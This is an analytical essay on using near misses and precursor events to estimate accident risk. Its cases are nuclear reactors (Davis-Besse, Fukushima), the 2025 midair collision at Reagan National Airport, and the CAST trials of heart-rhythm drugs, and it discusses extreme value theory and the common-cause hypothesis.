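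The Davis-Besse operators also misread their stuck valve, but the NRC's entry covers only the equipment. The omission matters because a crew that misreads a leak may shut off working pumps. Suppose the emergency pumps fail once in 1,000 demands. If a stuck valve leads to core damage only when the pumps fail, the score is 10⁻³, but it rises to about 10⁻¹ if there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the crew misreads the leak and stops the pumps for too long.

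Corcoran writes that before the accident few reactor engineers, if any, would have believed that operators could misread a stuck valve. The 1977 event was evidence that they could. If one engineer thought crews would make this mistake 1 time in 1,000 and another thought 1 time in 10, a single misreading would favor the second estimate by a likelihood ratio of 100. Cases in which other crews handled a stuck valve correctly would weaken that evidence, but the operators' mistake would still deserve more attention than the stuck valve itself.

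Minarick and Kukielka recorded human error in about 38% of their 52 significant precursors. But recording that an error caused one event does not establish how often other crews would repeat it in worse conditions. Estimating that requires asking what the operators believed at the time, which cannot be learned from a list of failed equipment.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse and gaps in the models

In 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found that acid from the reactor's coolant had corroded the steel head of the reactor vessel. The NRC scored the event at 6 × 10⁻³, combining the damage to the head with two other problems that might have disabled emergency cooling after a leak. Debris could have blocked the sump that supplies the pumps with water, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated.

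The score describes the danger reasonably well, but it came only after the discovery. Corcoran lists many earlier signs, including rust-coloured acid deposits, clogged filters in the radiation monitors, incomplete inspections and news of cracks at similar plants. Managers had treated these as separate nuisances. A precursor program can score an event only after someone has recognised it as part of a path to core damage, and at Davis-Besse nobody made that connection until the nozzle repair exposed the damage.

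Other events are missing from the risk models. Wheatley and colleagues report that the models missed 30% of American precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. They take the figure from SECY-10-0125, a 2010 paper by NRC staff on the state of the precursor program and its models. They attribute the gap to the NRC's models, but a companion paper, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), refers only to "their PSA" (probabilistic safety assessment). It is therefore unclear whether the models belonged to the NRC or to the plants.

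The 30% is a share of events, so the models did not necessarily miss 30% of the risk. The missing events could have been minor or included the worst. The figure also covers only gaps that an actual event had exposed, so it excludes accident paths that have never begun.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency*, argue that the modelled rates are also too low for a mathematical reason. Risk models usually multiply the rate of disturbances by the average share of time the protection is unavailable. This underestimates the accident rate if disturbances are more common when the protection is down. In the earlier example, the generator is out of order 4% of the time. If repair work on generators sometimes causes power failures, so that 10% of power losses happen while the generator is out, the true accident rate is 2.5 times the modelled one.

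Wortman and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop using these rates, but they acknowledge that plant records are insufficient to measure how strongly the two are linked, and the size of the error depends on that. Precursor scores avoid part of the problem, because analysts scoring a disturbance account for the equipment that was actually out of order when it happened.

### Worldwide experience and the 2011 tsunami

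By 2018, commercial reactors had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. They leave out experimental reactors and accidents that melted less than about 1% of the core. The average rate is therefore 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

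International guidelines allow a modelled rate of up to 10⁻⁴ for older plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. At 10⁻⁵, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.15, with an 86% chance of none. The record rules out 10⁻⁵ as an average for the whole history. Whether it rules out 10⁻⁴ depends on how one counts Fukushima. At 10⁻⁴, the expected number would have been 1.5, and the chance of five or more is about 2%. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as one accident brings the total to three, and the chance of three or more is about 19%, which is compatible with the guideline.

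An average over 15,000 reactor-years mixes old plants with improved ones, so Wheatley and colleagues also used precursors to estimate rates by region and period:

| Region | Reactor-years | Rate from precursors (× 10⁻⁴) | Added by the major accidents and related events (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| United States, since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
| Northern and Western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
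| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The American estimate since 1980 agrees with the plants' risk models, which generally give rates below 10⁻⁴. The lack of an accident in those 3,440 reactor-years is much weaker evidence, because by the rule of three it only puts the rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁴. The precursors therefore provide most of the support for the lower figure. But analysts calculate precursor scores with the same kind of model, so the scores are not an independent check. If the models leave out a type of accident, both estimates will be too low.

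The figures for other regions are rougher because Wheatley and colleagues derived them by converting ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7, into approximate core damage probabilities. A near miss that harms nobody and releases nothing can score at most 3, even if it had more than a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident. Reporting also varies by region. North America has 29% of the world's reactor-years but 55% of the safety-relevant events in their database, while Eastern Europe has 15% of the reactor-years and 9% of the events. Differences between the plants may explain some of this, but differences in reporting probably contribute too.

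The method fails most clearly in Japan, Korea and India. Without the Fukushima events, their precursor rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is close to the Western figures. That rate implies about 0.4 accidents in 2,800 reactor-years, but three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not fully capture rare events more severe than a plant was designed to withstand.

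Precursors work best when an accident requires several separate failures, because each failure will sometimes happen alone and leave a record. A large tsunami can cut outside power, flood the generators and disable the pumps within an hour, and there may be no partial failures on record from the decades before. The best precursor to the Fukushima Daiichi accident came too late to serve as a warning, because the same tsunami caused it. It happened at Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away, where the sea also flooded the plant, but one of the four outside power lines survived and the operators prevented core damage.

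## Aircraft near misses at Washington's Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. Unlike the Fukushima accident, which had few recorded precursors, this collision came after radar had recorded 15,214 occasions in just over three years on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft passed close to each other near the airport.

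### A helicopter route beneath a landing path

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the final report on the collision by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had placed a helicopter route close to the path of aircraft landing on one of the airport's runways. The board lists this decision first among the causes.

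Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac, across the water from the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Aircraft landing on runway 33 passed over it. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline was about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew farther out over the river. The route chart set no limit on how far out it could fly. Army standards allowed pilots to deviate by more than that 75 feet, up to 100 feet above or below their intended altitude.

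FAA staff testified that they had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, but most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that the altitude limit ensured separation. In practice, separation depended on controllers and pilots. Controllers often told helicopters to wait while an aircraft landed on runway 33, although no procedure required it. At other times they used visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

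On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both the helicopters and the aeroplanes. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the crew of the jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway. The controller later told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33, but they did not receive that word because of poor radio reception. Five aeroplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported having the traffic in sight but had not positively identified the jet.

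Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's collision-avoidance system had warned its crew of traffic, but its designers had disabled its climb and descend commands below 900 feet, partly to avoid nuisance alarms.

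### Close encounters from 2021 to 2024

Commercial aircraft made 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. Analysts counted their encounters with helicopters by distance:

| Sideways distance | Vertical distance | Events | Events per month | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 operations |
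| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 operations |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,100 operations |

The two smaller groups are subsets of the first. The 85 events are 0.009% of operations, although the NTSB gives the figure as 0.004%. All 85 involved arriving aircraft, and about half of operations are arrivals, so the rate was about 1 in 5,600 landings.

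The 15,214 encounters are weak evidence of danger by themselves. Many may have been routine, with a helicopter pilot watching the aeroplane from most of a mile away, and the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other. The 85 events are stronger evidence, because an airliner on approach covers 1,500 feet in about seven seconds.

Those 39 months without a collision were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they were compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1 in 315,000 operations, or nearly one a year at this airport.

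### Advice to move the route

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 collision. Controllers at the airport had formed a helicopter working group that year, and after the near miss the group proposed moving the section of Route 4 beside the airport east, over a motorway. One member told investigators that the proposal had gone to the tower's manager and that they knew of no formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of security or continuity of government. Members said they had raised the idea again in later years. The NTSB could not obtain any documents recording the requests or the answers, so this account relies on interviews and testimony.

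In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. It had chosen them by reviewing automated reports of risky encounters. The FAA office responsible for charts confirmed that it had received the request in 2023, but declined to add the hotspots because under its chart rules the term applied only to places on the ground.

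FAA rules also required an annual review of each helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce evidence that anyone had reviewed this one. Six weeks after the accident, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport.

### Who held the data

Records of close calls were spread across at least seven systems. Some of these systems fed into Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program in which the FAA and airlines pool safety data.

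| Record | Entries for the area around the airport | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
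| NASA's voluntary reporting scheme | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Automated risk reports from radar | 874 encounters, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Reconstructed flight paths | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss reports | None | The Army |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 radar events are different sets, and the matching totals are a coincidence.

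The automated reports came closest to a risk score. Software scanned radar data for aircraft that came near each other and calculated an index from their distance, predicted closest approach and closing speed. If the index passed a threshold, the software sent the encounter to FAA reviewers. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the board's chair, Homendy, the reviewers relied on their own judgment and looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. They did not normally search for pilots' voluntary reports of the same event. They classed none of the 874 encounters as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

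Nuclear analysts estimate how likely an event was to end in core damage, whether or not the operator broke a rule. The FAA's reviewers instead asked whether anyone had broken a rule, but a helicopter pilot using visual separation could follow every rule and still pass within a few hundred feet of an airliner.

Collision-avoidance alarms made the airport look safer than it was, because the systems do not issue commands to climb or descend below 900 feet on descent. They therefore issued none in the last part of the approach, where aircraft crossed Route 4. The systems issued 13.9 of these commands per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges farther from the runways but could not see the same pattern closer in, partly because about half of the commercial aircraft did not record the milder "traffic" warnings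 that still work at low altitude.

The Army did not take part in ASIAS or collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor how pilots flew them. FAA radar later showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months before the accident exceeded the altitude limit at least once. PSA Airlines had its own pilots' reports and some alarm data, but not the FAA's distance measurements.

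Lack of access therefore helps to explain why the Army and the airline missed the danger, but not why the FAA did, since its air traffic organisation had nearly all the data. The organisation used the reconstructed flight paths mainly to study efficiency, and its staff did not routinely add up the encounters in either radar system. In 2022 it introduced a process for analysing encounters in aggregate, but suspended it for revision after three months. It also had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could readily compare airports or years. Homendy reports that FAA officials admitted missing the signs. The board has asked the agency to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.

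### From close encounters to a collision rate

To turn a count of close encounters into a collision rate, analysts need the probability that a close encounter ends in a collision. When no collision has happened, they can estimate that probability using one method from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare waves. Researchers have since tried the same approach on rare behaviour by AI models.

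Suppose an airport records 400 passes within 800 metres over ten years. Of these, 100 are within 400 metres and 25 within 200 metres, so each halving of the distance divides the count by four. Suppose also that aircraft collide when their centres come within 25 metres, which is 800 metres halved five times. The expected number of collisions in ten years is then 400 ÷ 4⁵, or about 0.4, although none has happened.

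The result depends heavily on the pattern continuing. It would be 1.6 collisions if each halving divided the count by three, and 0.13 if each divided it by five.

The theory gives a reason to expect a regular pattern. For many kinds of random variable, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow one family of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. Analysts can therefore ignore the ordinary encounters and fit a curve to the closest ones. For distances that can shrink to zero, the formula is:

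probability of collision ≈ (*N*/*n*) × (*λ*/*u*)^*k*

Here *n* is the number of encounters, *N* is the number closer than the threshold *u*, and *λ* is the distance at which the aircraft touch. The exponent *k*, which is 2 in the example above, measures how quickly encounters become rarer as the distance falls.

Figuet, Monstein and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Zurich Airport in *Data-driven mid-air collision risk modelling using extreme-value theory*. They studied the risk that an aircraft abandoning its landing on one runway would hit another taking off from a second runway. They combined 386 recorded aborted landings with 2,522 recorded departures to simulate 973,492 pairs. None of the pairs collided, but the closest passed 78 metres apart, and 73 came within the chosen threshold of 940 metres.

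The analysis counted any pass within 55 metres as a collision and estimated *k* at about 1.9. The estimated probability of a collision was 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per pair. Pilots abandon about 3.3 landings in 1,000 on that runway, which reduces the estimate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per departure, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. For the simulated pairs, the method gave an upper bound about a third as large as the one from the rule of three. The interval probably understates the true uncertainty, because the same 386 aborted landings are reused across the pairs.

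Figuet and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far beyond the data and note that the choice of threshold can change the result. Their own estimate stayed fairly stable when they varied the threshold.

A more serious problem arises when people behave differently in the encounters that end in collisions. For example, in 9,990 of 10,000 encounters, the helicopter pilot might see the aeroplane and stay at least 150 metres away, while in the other ten the pilot is watching the wrong aircraft. A curve fitted to the 9,990 would put the chance of a collision at zero, and the ten that carry all the risk may be too few to change the curve. At Reagan, a record of how often pilots had misidentified traffic might have been more useful than thousands of extra distance measurements.

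The Zurich study avoided this problem by narrowing its question. It started with about 800 aborted landings and excluded many in which controllers had turned the aircraft early. Its estimate therefore describes the published procedure without that help, which makes it useful for judging the procedure but not for forecasting actual collisions.

The totals from Reagan are too coarse to extrapolate from reliably. Suppose two aircraft collide if they come within 75 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. If the 85 closest events were spread evenly over all separations up to 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, the expected number of collisions in 39 months would be 85 × (75/1,500) × (20/200) ≈ 0.4, or about one every eight years.

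However, across the three groups, encounters seem to become rarer much faster than this. Tightening the sideways limit about tenfold cut the count 72-fold, and halving the vertical limit seems to have cut it about 13-fold. Extending both trends gives 0.00006 collisions, or one in 55,000 years. To choose between such estimates, analysts would need the individual distances, which the FAA had, and some knowledge of what the pilots could see.

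### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

Preventing accidents by studying near misses makes sense only if the two have similar causes. Safety researchers call this assumption the common-cause hypothesis. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) traces it to H. W. Heinrich, an American who worked in industrial insurance. In 1931 Heinrich estimated that, for every accident causing a disabling injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. After classifying 50,000 accidents, he claimed that all three kinds had the same main causes. But he gave each accident only one cause, apparently made all the classifications himself and reported no check on their reliability.

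People have often confused Heinrich's ratio with his separate claim about causes. A later study of 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage. Such ratios differ between industries and may not be stable over time. Even a stable ratio would not establish that minor and serious accidents have the same causes.

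The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, written with two co-authors, rejected the hypothesis. It reported that electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary injuries. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of the most serious cases. A company that spent its whole safety budget on the most common injuries might do little to prevent electrocutions.

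Wright considers these figures irrelevant because they compare types of accident, not the errors and conditions behind them. To test the hypothesis more directly, she sorted 240 incidents from one British railway company into those that caused injury or death, those that caused damage, and near misses. She then coded their causes using a list of 21 factors. Only three differed significantly between the groups: errors from lack of knowledge, problems with training, and problems with procedures.

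Wright calls the result "qualified support", which seems fair. With 240 incidents split into three groups, a real difference in a less common factor could easily go undetected. The incidents also came from both management reports and a voluntary scheme, so differences in what people chose to mention could have created false differences in causes or hidden real ones.

The Reagan records support the hypothesis in part. Earlier reports described missing traffic warnings, helicopters flying above their altitude limit, confusion around runway 33 and the strain of combining two controllers' jobs. All of these played some part in the collision.

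Between April 2023 and March 2025, collision-avoidance systems issued 366 alarms with instructions to climb or descend within ten nautical miles of the airport. Analysts could identify the other aircraft with confidence in 123 cases. Of those aircraft, 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators, although military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the nearby routes. Anyone using the alarms to decide which operators to talk to would probably have wrongly started with the police and medical operators.

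### Near misses as reassurance

People can also recognize a near miss and draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In their first study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to a success, and lower when they led to a failure.

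The second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive in conditions that could damage its wheels. Students' pay depended on the results. Everyone received data on past failures and could look up estimates of wheel damage, but only one group read that earlier missions had come through similar conditions unharmed. Dillon and Tinsley found that this group took more risks.

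Feeling safer after a lucky escape is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a driver does not know whether a storm has a 10% or a 40% chance of breaking a wheel. The probability of surviving three storms is 0.73 at the lower risk and 0.22 at the higher one, so surviving them favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. But a driver who already has a reliable estimate should not lower it much after three storms without damage. And if an inspection finds the wheel cracked almost through, the same three storms become evidence of danger. A record of only "no damage" omits the wheel's condition, which would show whether the driver should feel safer.

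In a follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Most of these choices were in imagined situations, so the study is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is in a control tower or an airline.

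Something similar may have happened at Reagan. One Army pilot estimated that he had flown Route 4 about 200 times and had met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. Each time he met traffic, the controller had told him to wait. The possibility of a conflict had "never even crossed his mind". Homendy similarly says that controllers had seen visual separation work so often that they found it harder to notice when it was failing.

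The tower's working group, however, had understood the 2013 near miss as a warning and asked for the route to be moved, which required a decision from managers above them. Tinsley has since written that poor leadership, as well as psychology, can keep organisations from learning from near misses.

With the Boeing 737 MAX, a regulator did turn a precursor into a forecast. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The crew switched off the electric trim motor through which the system worked, and landed safely. The next day, the fault recurred with a different crew, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the design, if left unchanged, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault,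 and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The forecast covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet, so a second crash within five months of the first suggests that the estimate was too low.

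## Heart-rhythm drugs that corrected the rhythm and raised deaths

In the 1980s, heart doctors used a warning sign to judge a treatment, whereas nuclear and aviation analysts mostly use warning signs to estimate risk. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking the placebo.

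### The reasoning of the 1980s

After a heart attack, damaged muscle in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, often sets off extra beats, which many patients do not notice. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, report that patients with more of these beats had a fourfold higher death rate. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, adds that the beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so they seemed to be more than a sign of a badly damaged heart.

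It was also plausible that extra beats caused deaths, because a badly timed one can start ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra beats better than the older drugs and had milder side effects. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

No trial that counted deaths had shown that correcting abnormal heart rhythms in heart attack patients reduced deaths. According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, earlier trials had tested only whether the drugs reduced abnormal rhythms, and a 1983 review of the accumulated evidence found no sign that they reduced deaths. Some trials had suggested that the drugs were lethal, but their results stayed unpublished for commercial reasons.

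The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening rhythm disorders, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. By April 1989 about 200,000 people were taking them, according to an FDA estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*. Officials believed most of these people had disorders that were not life-threatening.

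### How the trial worked

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, began with a pilot study. According to CDEK, a database of drug trials, the study randomly assigned 502 patients to one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each patient for a year. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed extra heartbeats with no sign of major toxicity.

With about 100 patients in each group, the pilot was too small to give much reassurance about deaths. At the rates later seen in the main trial, about 8 in 100 patients on encainide or flecainide would have died or had a cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 3 or 4 in 100 on placebo. Chance alone often produces a gap that size in groups so small.

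The main study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, which caused few or no symptoms. In most of them, the heart pumped less strongly than normal.

Each patient first went through an open-label phase, in which everyone knew which drug the patient was taking. Doctors tried one or more of the three drugs, in random order, until one worked. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's description of the trial, defines success as a fall of at least 80% in extra beats and at least 90% in runs of rapid beats. Patients whose rhythm got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, went no further. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and 1,727 (75%) had met that standard and moved on to the main comparison.

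The investigators then randomly assigned these patients either to keep taking the drug that had worked or to switch to a matching placebo. The primary outcome was death from an abnormal rhythm or a cardiac arrest from which doctors revived the patient. Death from any cause was a secondary outcome.

The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. They chose a one-sided test at the 5% level, which could show only whether the drug was better than placebo and could not distinguish a drug that killed patients from one that did nothing. DeMets and Friedman explain that the trial did not aim to prove harm, and that an independent safety board was unlikely to let a trial continue long enough to prove it.

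The trial's safety board reviewed this plan in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled. It asked for stronger evidence of benefit, equivalent to the usual two-sided test. This stricter standard cut the chance of detecting a benefit of the planned size to about 85%. The board also added an advisory boundary for harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

### Deaths on encainide and flecainide

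In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the two groups labelled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The board chose not to ask which group was which, because these deaths were only about 5% of the number the investigators expected by the end.

If the drugs had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 19 would occur by chance about once in 1,200 trials. Staff later searched the clinics for unreported deaths, and the September figures rose to 10 and 22. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 20 trials. The original count was right about which group had more deaths, but the missing reports had made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

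By April 1989 the gap in deaths between the drug and placebo groups had grown. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs when only about 15% of the planned number of events had been recorded. Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said he was "truly stunned and shocked."

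The final figures, after a mean follow-up of ten months, include events that the clinics reported late:

| Death or cardiac arrest | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Risk ratio | Difference per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an abnormal rhythm | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | 2.6 | +3.5 |
| From other heart causes | 17 (2.3%) | 5 (0.7%) | 3.3 | +1.6 |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.7%) | 0.6 | −0.3 |
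| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | 2.4 | +4.8 |

The overall risk ratio of 2.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.7. The absolute difference is one additional death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated. Published accounts often describe all 63 events on the drugs and all 26 on placebo as deaths, but the table of causes that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that doctors revived 7 of the patients on the drugs and 1 on placebo. Counting only the 56 and 25 deaths gives a risk ratio of 2.2.

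About a third of the additional events came from heart problems other than an abnormal rhythm, mostly new heart attacks in which the heart became too weak to maintain the circulation. The drugs therefore seem to have done more than disturb the rhythm. A trial that counted only deaths from abnormal rhythms would have missed part of the harm.

Non-fatal complications did not signal the higher risk of death, because patients on the drugs were no more likely than those on placebo to faint, develop heart failure or have a dangerous rhythm that they survived.

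### The disputed national death toll

Estimates of how many people the drugs killed outside the trial differ widely. Testing Treatments cites an estimate that, at the peak of their use, the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths in the United States each year, more than the number of Americans killed in action during the whole Vietnam War.

Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested similar claims from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* by comparing drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease. The death rate fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990. The researchers saw no departure from this steady decline and concluded that the drugs could not have caused an additional 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

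By a rough calculation from the trial's results, the two drugs would have caused a little under 10,000 additional deaths a year if all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the trial's patients, and about 2,400 if only a quarter of them had. An estimate in the tens of thousands would probably be right only if other rhythm drugs were also killing patients.

Anderson and colleagues' evidence is also weaker than it looks. An additional 6,000 deaths is about 2.5 per 100,000 Americans, roughly half the average yearly fall in the death rate. Ruling out an increase that small requires assuming that the rate would otherwise have fallen almost perfectly steadily. Total sales of the wider class of drugs did not grow, because the new drugs partly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also dangerous, the switch would not have shown up in the national figures. Thousands of deaths are plausible,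 but neither side's evidence supports a precise number.

### How the drugs could cause fatal rhythms

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium flows in through channels in its surface, and the channels then need a moment to recover. Encainide and flecainide block these channels and take 15 to 20 seconds to detach, which slows the recovery. An extra beat that starts too early then reaches cells that cannot fire yet, so it dies out. Doctors saw this on their recordings as successful suppression of extra beats.

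An extra beat is dangerous when it starts where the cells on one side have recovered enough to fire and those on the other have not. The signal then travels in one direction only. It may loop round, reach the cells that could not fire after they have recovered, and keep circling. This makes the heart beat very fast, and it may stop pumping effectively.

*Proarrhythmic Response to Sodium Channel Blockade* (Starmer, Lastra and colleagues, 1991) simulated this in a computer model of a strand of heart cells. Without a drug, an extra beat travelled in only one direction if it started within a 6-millisecond window. With a hypothetical drug that came off the sodium channels slowly, the window opened 341 milliseconds later and lasted 38 milliseconds.

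A wider window can outweigh the suppression of extra beats. Suppose the beats come at random moments and a drug removes 80% of them, the minimum reduction required for entry to the trial. Because the window is more than six times as wide, the number of beats that fall within it still rises by about 27%. If the drug removes 90%, the number falls by about 37%. The model explains how a drug could suppress extra beats and still increase the danger, but it does not establish that encainide and flecainide did so in patients.

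Ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, makes the problem worse. The affected cells lose part of their resting electrical charge, which leaves fewer sodium channels available. When Starmer and colleagues reduced this charge in their model, the window widened from 6 to 14 milliseconds even without a drug.

Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, looked for this effect in the trial's records. They counted each patient's first event, whether sudden death, new or worsening chest pain, or a non-fatal heart attack. The totals were almost the same, at 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. This suggests that the drugs made each episode of ischaemia about three times as likely to kill, without causing more episodes.

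On these figures, patients on the drugs had 76 non-fatal episodes and patients on placebo had 112. Counting only non-fatal episodes would have made the drugs look protective, but near misses can also become less common because more episodes end in death.

Greenberg and colleagues did this analysis after the trial's results were out. They assumed that the chest pain and non-fatal heart attacks resulted from ischaemia, and inferred from the matching totals and the timing of the events that the sudden deaths did too. The trial's main report, which looked at each complication separately, found no difference in new heart attacks or chest pain, so the pattern depends partly on how Greenberg's group combined the events. But the drugs did the most harm to patients whose first heart attack was of a type that often leaves living muscle short of blood, which supports the inference about ischaemia.

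In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) accept the trial's finding but argue that doctors have applied it too widely. Nearly 80% of the patients entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and about a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Some later studies found no increase in deaths among patients with stable heart disease who took flecainide, but most of these studies were not randomised, and doctors may have given the drug to healthier patients. In one large group, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs of this type than on an alternative.

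### The second trial, with moricizine

Moricizine remained in the study in 1989. It had suppressed extra beats less well than the other two drugs, so only 272 patients had entered the comparison of moricizine with placebo. Few of them had died, slightly fewer on moricizine than on placebo. Moricizine also detaches from sodium channels within about a second, which should make it less dangerous, according to Starmer and colleagues.

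The investigators redesigned the trial as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they chose patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and a heart attack in the previous 4 to 90 days, and allowed a higher dose. They also compared moricizine with placebo or no treatment from the first day. In the first trial, every patient had taken an active drug during the opening phase, and more seemed to die than expected, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible.

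Within two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the other group. The risk ratio is 5.6, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 19. In July 1991, the board recommended stopping the trial.

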